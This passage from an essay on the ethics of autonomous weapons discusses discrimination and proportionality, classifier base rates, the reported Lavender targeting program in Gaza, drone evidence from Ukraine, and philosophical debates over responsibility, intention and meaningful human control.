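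Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, partly because a person's status often depends on context. One of its examples is a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may understand what is happening, while a machine may detect two armed people and a third running towards it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey noted that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian essentially as anyone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer very little to encode. A machine would also have to recognise when fighters have surrendered or been put out of action by wounds, because they then gain protection.

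The two sides are partly discussing different settings. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow, who opposes most autonomous weapons, endorses confining them to narrow uses, and Schmitt does not claim that a weapon suitable for the open sea is also suitable for a market. They disagree about towns. Part of the Human Rights Watch argument about towns is now out of date, since image models can recognise children with toy guns in a clear picture. These models are much less useful when the relevant fact isn't visible. For example, a farmer loses his protection from attack while he carries a militia's ammunition to its guns, but not while he carries flour home, and the sacks may look the same.

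Proportionality is harder to automate than discrimination. Whether a man is a fighter is usually a matter of fact, so engineers can check a classifier's output against captured records or later interviews. No record could show whether nine civilian deaths were excessive for the destruction of a bridge, because lives and military gains have no common unit and the bridge's value depends on whether the army plans to cross the river tomorrow. Sharkey distinguishes the easy problem of choosing the weapon and angle that will hurt the fewest people from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. The governor handles the easy problem by searching through release points, but for the hard one it relies on a table that a person filled in.

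Schmitt thinks something like this could suffice, because armed forces already estimate civilian deaths before air strikes and officers could set limits for a machine in advance. Sassòli would require the machine to receive constant updates about military plans. Without them, a limit that was reasonable at launch may permit an unjust attack if the mortar crew in the farmyard has since run out of ammunition. Updates would not help if the officers' limit allowed too many civilian deaths from the start.

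### Why an accurate classifier can flag mostly civilians

The share of fighters in a population affects discrimination as much as the quality of the software does. Take an invented city with 1,000,000 adults, of whom 2%, or 20,000, are fighters. A classifier catches 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. It therefore flags 19,000 fighters, but it also flags 49,000 of the 980,000 civilians. The chance that a flagged person is a fighter is

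19,000 / (19,000 + 49,000) ≈ 28%.

An army that attacked everyone this classifier flagged would attack mostly civilians, even though the classifier labels 950,000 of the million people correctly and its manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. For nine in ten of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of civilians.

Human review can help a great deal if it is independent. If analysts with separate evidence made errors at the same rates as the software, and the army attacked only people whom both had identified as fighters, 88% of those people would be fighters. If the analysts only checked that each person was male, and half of the wrongly flagged civilians were women, 44% would be fighters.

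The same arithmetic supports Schmitt. Along a trench line where 980 of 1,000 people are fighters, this classifier would flag 931 fighters and one civilian.

### Lavender and the bombing of Gaza

The Israeli army reportedly screened Gaza's whole population in much this way. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a program, Lavender, that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham explains that Lavender gave each of Gaza's more than two million residents a score for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The army treated anyone above a threshold as a militant.

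One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers knew that Lavender made what they regarded as errors in roughly 10% of cases. The army often bombed the men at home at night, with their families present, because the men were easier to find there. According to Abraham, the rules allowed soldiers to knowingly kill up to 20 civilians along with a suspected junior militant, and hundreds along with a senior commander.

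If the 10% error rate applied to everyone flagged, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes. That would still be a remarkably good result, because among roughly a million adults, Lavender would have wrongly flagged well under half a percent of civilians. But the 10% figure is open to doubt. Abraham's sources traced it to a manual check of several hundred names for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and had civilian employees. A check that counted a clerk as a correct result would miss the kind of error that the principle of discrimination forbids.

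The Israeli military denied most of this. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, said that analysts examined each target independently, and denied using AI to identify "terrorist operatives", as The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* also reports. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that in both the military's and the officers' accounts, software screens the data first, and the dispute is over how carefully people checked its results. If the checks were as brief as the officers said, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that the likely causes were tired analysts, pressure to produce targets, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer.

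In 2025, Abraham reported that an internal Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead in May, when the Gaza health ministry's count of all deaths was about 53,000. Together, these figures imply that 83% of the dead were civilians. The calculation treats everyone the database did not name as a civilian, so the percentage is too high if the army also killed fighters it had not identified. It also does not measure Lavender's accuracy, because a system that never misidentified anyone would produce the same percentage if each strike on a fighter also killed five members of his family.

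The argument grew fiercer in 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *'NAZA'*, introduce a documentary based on testimony from people involved in the strikes and named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, replies that the film misrepresents a system designed to minimise casualties, and he doubts that the film's witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violated the laws of war. The two sides still disagree about basic facts, and no outside investigator has published a check of the names Lavender flagged.

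In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) makes the broadest claim, that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. But Ben Daniel also reports that Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. A government with that attitude might have bombed heavily without any software. Ben Daniel is more persuasive when he argues that thousands of separate approvals made the bombing look lawful to the officers who carried it out.

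By both accounts, humans approved the strikes, so Lavender was a decision-support system, and Gaza does not show how an autonomous weapon would behave. Human approval may have been a weak safeguard there, though. If the officers' account is right, the 20-second check was hardly more independent than the check for maleness in the invented city. Gaza also exposes a gap in Arkin's case. His table and the army's reported rule both rank the target and set a permitted level of civilian harm. A governor that enforced the army's numbers exactly and without anger would have allowed the same deaths.

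### Evidence from Ukraine and air defence

The war in Ukraine has given armies far more experience with autonomy, but the published figures mostly measure whether drones hit what their pilots aim at. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise a drone's success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The pilot typically picks the target, and software steers the last stretch, when jamming may cut the radio link. Fewer stray explosions may well spare some civilians, but a hit on an ambulance that the pilot mistook for a troop carrier still counts as a success.

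Air defence offers older but more direct evidence about misidentification. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew, who had very little time to decide, accepted the classification. Friendly aircraft outnumbered Iraqi missiles by thousands to one, so even a low error rate was dangerous, as in the invented city. These mistakes also happened in open sky, which is about as simple a setting as an autonomous weapon is likely to operate in.

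The most encouraging example for Arkin's argument comes from Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, which said in July 2025 that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. The robots could hold their fire without putting any Ukrainian at risk, but it was their human operators, watching through cameras, who recognised that the men were surrendering.

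## Who is responsible, whose intention counts, and how much human control is required

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

If the Ukrainian brigade had sent machines that shot those Russians as they gave themselves up, someone ought to have stood trial. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a similar case and concluded that there would be nobody to try. An aircraft controlled by advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows that the men are surrendering and kills them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

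1. An army may use a weapon in a just war only if it is normally possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When the machine itself chose to kill, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it, and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the machine might err, or if it has learned to act in ways they could not predict.
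4. The commander is not responsible, because her orders influenced the machine's choice without determining it.
5. The machine is not responsible, because holding it responsible would mean punishing it, and it cannot suffer.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives deserve to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war, so he objects only to weapons that typically create a responsibility gap.

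Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real choices, so the adults who armed him do not fully control whom he shoots, but he understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects advanced weapons to fall between a tool and a responsible person in the same way. An army could still blame the commander, but he thinks that would be unfair to her.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers works against his argument. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that when children abducted and armed by the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa kill for it, its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible. Even in a better cause, it is negligent to give a lethal task to someone who isn't competent to do it. A commander is negligent in the same way if she releases a machine that she knows might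 attack people who are surrendering. Sparrow's fourth premise therefore fails whenever the commander could have foreseen the danger. It is harder to say who is responsible when the designers tested the weapon properly and she used it as they intended, so she could not have foreseen that it would kill people it should have spared.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, believes that the military's existing idea of command responsibility is enough for autonomous weapons. His main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who, with other soldiers, raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Green had told his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had listed this as his only interest on a medical form. His guilt does not excuse the officers who kept him on duty. Schieman likens Green to a capable machine with no moral sense, and holds commanders responsible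 for what they should have known about such a soldier or machine. He takes this standard from the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general whom the United States executed for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines.

The legal doctrine of command responsibility does not fit autonomous weapons neatly, because it makes a superior liable for a subordinate's crime and a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander with her own recklessness in using the weapon. Yamashita's case is also an uncomfortable precedent. Justice Frank Murphy of the US Supreme Court protested that nobody had accused the general of ordering the atrocities or knowing about them. Sparrow feared this kind of unfairness. Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness", on the grounds that command has always been a heavy burden.

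Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, try to make it fair to hold someone responsible for what autonomous robots do by asking for a volunteer. Before an army deployed the robots, a president or general would sign a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment for whatever the robots did. A ship's captain already accepts something similar when she takes command. Champagne and Tonkens argue that if nobody will sign, the robots should not be used.

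Consent may make it less unfair to punish the signatory, but it does not make her guilty. A court would not let a mother serve her son's sentence for murder, however freely she offered. The proposal works better for forms of responsibility that do not require guilt. The signatory can resign and explain the death to the family, and her government can pay compensation. Leveringhaus notes that the United States paid the families of Afghans whom Staff Sergeant Robert Bales killed after leaving his base without permission. A general who knew that her career depended on how the robots behaved would probably also ask harder questions about their testing.

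Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault, but deny that this makes autonomous weapons unjust. If engineers build a bridge to a reasonable standard and it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, no one is to blame. They would set a similar "tolerance level" for robots, requiring that enemy civilians face a lower risk of wrongful death than from an all-human force, and that this risk be as low as technologically feasible. If a weapon falls short, the blame lies with whichever regulator, engineer or commander failed to do their part. A weapon that met the standard might still attack, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, and no one would be to blame for those deaths.

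This is the best of the three replies, because armies already accept the same thing about shells that land off target. Its weakness lies in who sets the standard. People who use a bridge can vote out the council that approved it, but villagers have no say over the regulator of an army that is attacking them. Comparing the robot with an all-human force may also be too lenient a test. If a remotely piloted drone would endanger the villagers less than the robot, they could fairly demand the drone. And a weapon that is safer in each attack can still kill more civilians if it leads the army to attack more often.

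So Sparrow's responsibility gap exists, but it is narrower than he thought. It would be common only if armies regularly released machines whose behaviour they could not predict. Leveringhaus observes that people who do this know they are imposing a risk on everyone in the area. If the risk is unreasonable, they are reckless and therefore to blame.

### Whether a machine can have the right intention

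In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who has also defended drones, made an argument that applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes. They imagine a racist who wants to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated mainly by that group invades his own, he enlists. He fights for a just cause, kills only combatants and respects proportionality, but he acts out of hatred. They think something is wrong with sending this man to war, and that the problem must be his reasons.

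Autonomous weapons do not hate anyone, but one objection compares them to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules without grasping why killing matters. If an army should prefer not to send him, the argument goes, it has the same reason not to send a machine, which cannot act for moral reasons at all. Proponents of this objection accept that the lives saved could outweigh it if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

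They also argued that moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules that a programmer could write down. The philosopher John Danaher replied in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) that machines could learn from examples instead. Language models have since proved him right about the method, as they can answer many moral questions sensibly without anyone having written the rules. This doesn't affect the argument from reasons, which concerns why a machine acts, not how well. But Danaher also described a choice between a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. The argument from reasons would seem to favor the soldier, but it would be hard to justify the additional victims to their families by saying that the soldier meant well.

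Purves and his co-authors admit that the argument has an odd consequence for landmines. It counts against a smart mine that can tell soldiers from children, because such a mine chooses whom to kill and does so without the right reasons. An ordinary mine is worse, but the objection doesn't apply to it because it chooses nobody. They would weigh the smart mine's advantages against the objection.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) disputes the comparison with soldiers. Regular troops are likely to act for the right reasons, but some will act out of hatred or revenge. No army has ideal soldiers, and a machine that cannot act for the wrong reasons would be inferior only to them. It may be preferable to regular troops.

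Some Christians require more than an absence of hatred. *An Evangelical Update to Just War Theory* (First Things, 2026), by a former naval officer who is now a chaplain, grounds just war in Christ's command to love one's enemies. Following the theologian Oliver O'Donovan, the chaplain holds that this duty falls on everyone who fights, as well as on governments. Soon after Russia invaded Crimea, the chaplain was standing watch one night in the Black Sea while a Russian ship shadowed theirs, and began to imagine another young officer on its bridge. The thought dulled the chaplain's animosity but did not weaken their commitment to duty. The chaplain argues that a war is just only if love and dignity are at its centre, and that AI can neither love nor recognise human dignity.

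This is a poor test of autonomy, as the chaplain's other story shows. A friend from the same parish killed people by remote control, went home each day to his children, and eventually took his own life. The chaplain calls such work dehumanising, even though a human was at the controls. If a commander can love her enemies while planning a bombardment, for instance by choosing a method that gives them a chance to surrender, she can also do so while setting the limits of an autonomous weapon.

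The obvious reply to all these arguments is that we don't expect weapons, such as bullets, to have reasons for killing. The post on the Blog of the APA treats near-future weapons as tools whose goals come from people. Leveringhaus agrees that a programmer who sets a machine to attack enemy soldiers has decided to kill, and that the machine selects only which of them dies. He also notes that philosophers disagree about how much intention matters. In the tradition that descends from Aquinas, the attacker's state of mind helps determine whether a killing is permissible, whereas many recent philosophers ask mainly whether the victim was liable to attack.

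If the weapon is only a tool, its lack of reasons is no more a defect than an artillery shell's, and the requirement of right intention applies to the people who order the attack. Much of Sparrow's responsibility gap also disappears, since it depended on the machine making its own choice. Critics cannot easily maintain both the objection about reasons and the one about responsibility. Skerker and colleagues, including Purves and Jenkins, later argued that whoever deploys the weapon commits the wrong by breaking an implicit contract between combatants. This would not persuade revisionists like McMahan, who deny that soldiers resisting an aggressor have agreed to let the enemy kill them.

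But the tool view holds commanders to a stricter standard than its defenders sometimes admit. A commander who shells a mortar, foreseeing that the shell will also kill the family in the cellar, is not aiming at the family. When an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter and attacks him, though, the farmer is the target. One such mistake may be an accident, but a commander who released a weapon in the invented city, knowing that about seven in ten of the people it selected would be civilians, could not honestly say she was aiming only at fighters.

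Leveringhaus, like Tomasi, values the soldier's capacity for mercy. He points out that once an army has released a weapon it cannot recall, nobody can revise the decision to kill. He concludes that the weapon's benefits must be large to justify losing the chance to reconsider, but not that this loss always makes using the weapon wrong.

### How much control is enough

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In a hypothetical case, a captain sends one over twenty square kilometres of farmland for an hour to destroy howitzers that are shelling a town. Her scouts saw no civilians there that morning. The munition recognises howitzers by their shape and heat, and enemy jamming will probably cut its radio link. Forty minutes later, an ambulance pulls up beside one of the guns to collect a wounded man.

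The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 and called for such control over each attack. It asked that the people responsible have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, that a human act start the attack, and that those people be accountable for the result. The captain meets the last two conditions. Whether she meets the first depends on what counts as one attack. The scouts' report may be enough if the whole hour is one attack, but if each dive is a separate attack, she needs to know about the ambulance. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes added a requirement for the capacity for timely human intervention, which the captain loses when the jamming starts.

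The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account in 2018. Their "tracking" condition requires the weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the weapon can do and appreciate their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a radio link, so the captain has meaningful control over a munition she cannot reach if it recognises ambulances and breaks off, and she knows its limits. If it recognises only howitzers, it fails the tracking condition, because it will dive when she would have reason to wait. An officer who approves targets on a screen can fail the tracing condition if he has little idea how the software chose them, like the officers who reportedly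 spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Its standard, which Albert and Maginnis still quoted in 2026, is "appropriate" human judgment rather than "control". The United States told other CCW members in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations. The 2023 text also requires a weapon to keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask for further input. The captain's munition meets this requirement fairly easily, since she chose the target type, the area and the hour. The directive also requires her to follow the law of war, under which the ambulance would still matter, but it does not require her to be watching when the ambulance arrives.

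Pope Leo's rule against entrusting lethal decisions to artificial systems is harder to apply. The captain has entrusted no decision to the munition if it is only a tool, but if choosing which howitzer to hit is a lethal decision, she has broken the rule even if no ambulance comes. His diplomats' November position is clearer. They would regulate the munition, because it selects guns and not people, unless it was likely to kill or injure someone by accident. Such an accident might well be likely near a battle where ambulances are collecting the wounded.

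Military ethicists have good reasons to prefer judgment to control. No one can steer an artillery shell after firing it, and a rule that required a permanent radio link would favour whichever side had the better jammers. Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and philosopher who flew Predators, defended remote warfare in a 2022 book partly because drone crews exercise human judgment from a distance. The same reasoning supports the directive's wording, although Chapa's crews could watch their targets and the captain cannot. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), written by a US naval officer, describes plans for teams that would combine a machine's precision with a human's awareness of the situation. A human partner might notice the ambulance if the radio link held.

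Schieman's account of command responsibility supports a similar standard. He describes Captor, an American Cold War sea mine that listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at them. The Navy controlled the mine by deciding when and where to lay it. Schieman thinks commanders can limit newer weapons in the same way, by time, place and type of target. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri, who similarly thinks the machine need not be a sophisticated moral reasoner if a conscientious officer uses it only where it can recognise the conditions that make an attack permissible.

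These arguments show that constant control is unnecessary, but they depend on the commander being conscientious. The directive's word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human control, so an army under pressure can lower its standard without breaking the rule. The directive requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons, but the deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. A better rule would let the weapon fly only as long as the commander's information is likely to stay true. An hour may be reasonable over open sea. Over farmland with wounded men in it, the commander should limit the flight to ten minutes or use a munition that can recognise an ambulance.

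States have not agreed on such a rule. In 2023, the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding in advance what kind it would be. The group's drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the two rival terms. At the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, but not to negotiate a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a stronger mandate. An instrument may turn out to be a non-binding political declaration.
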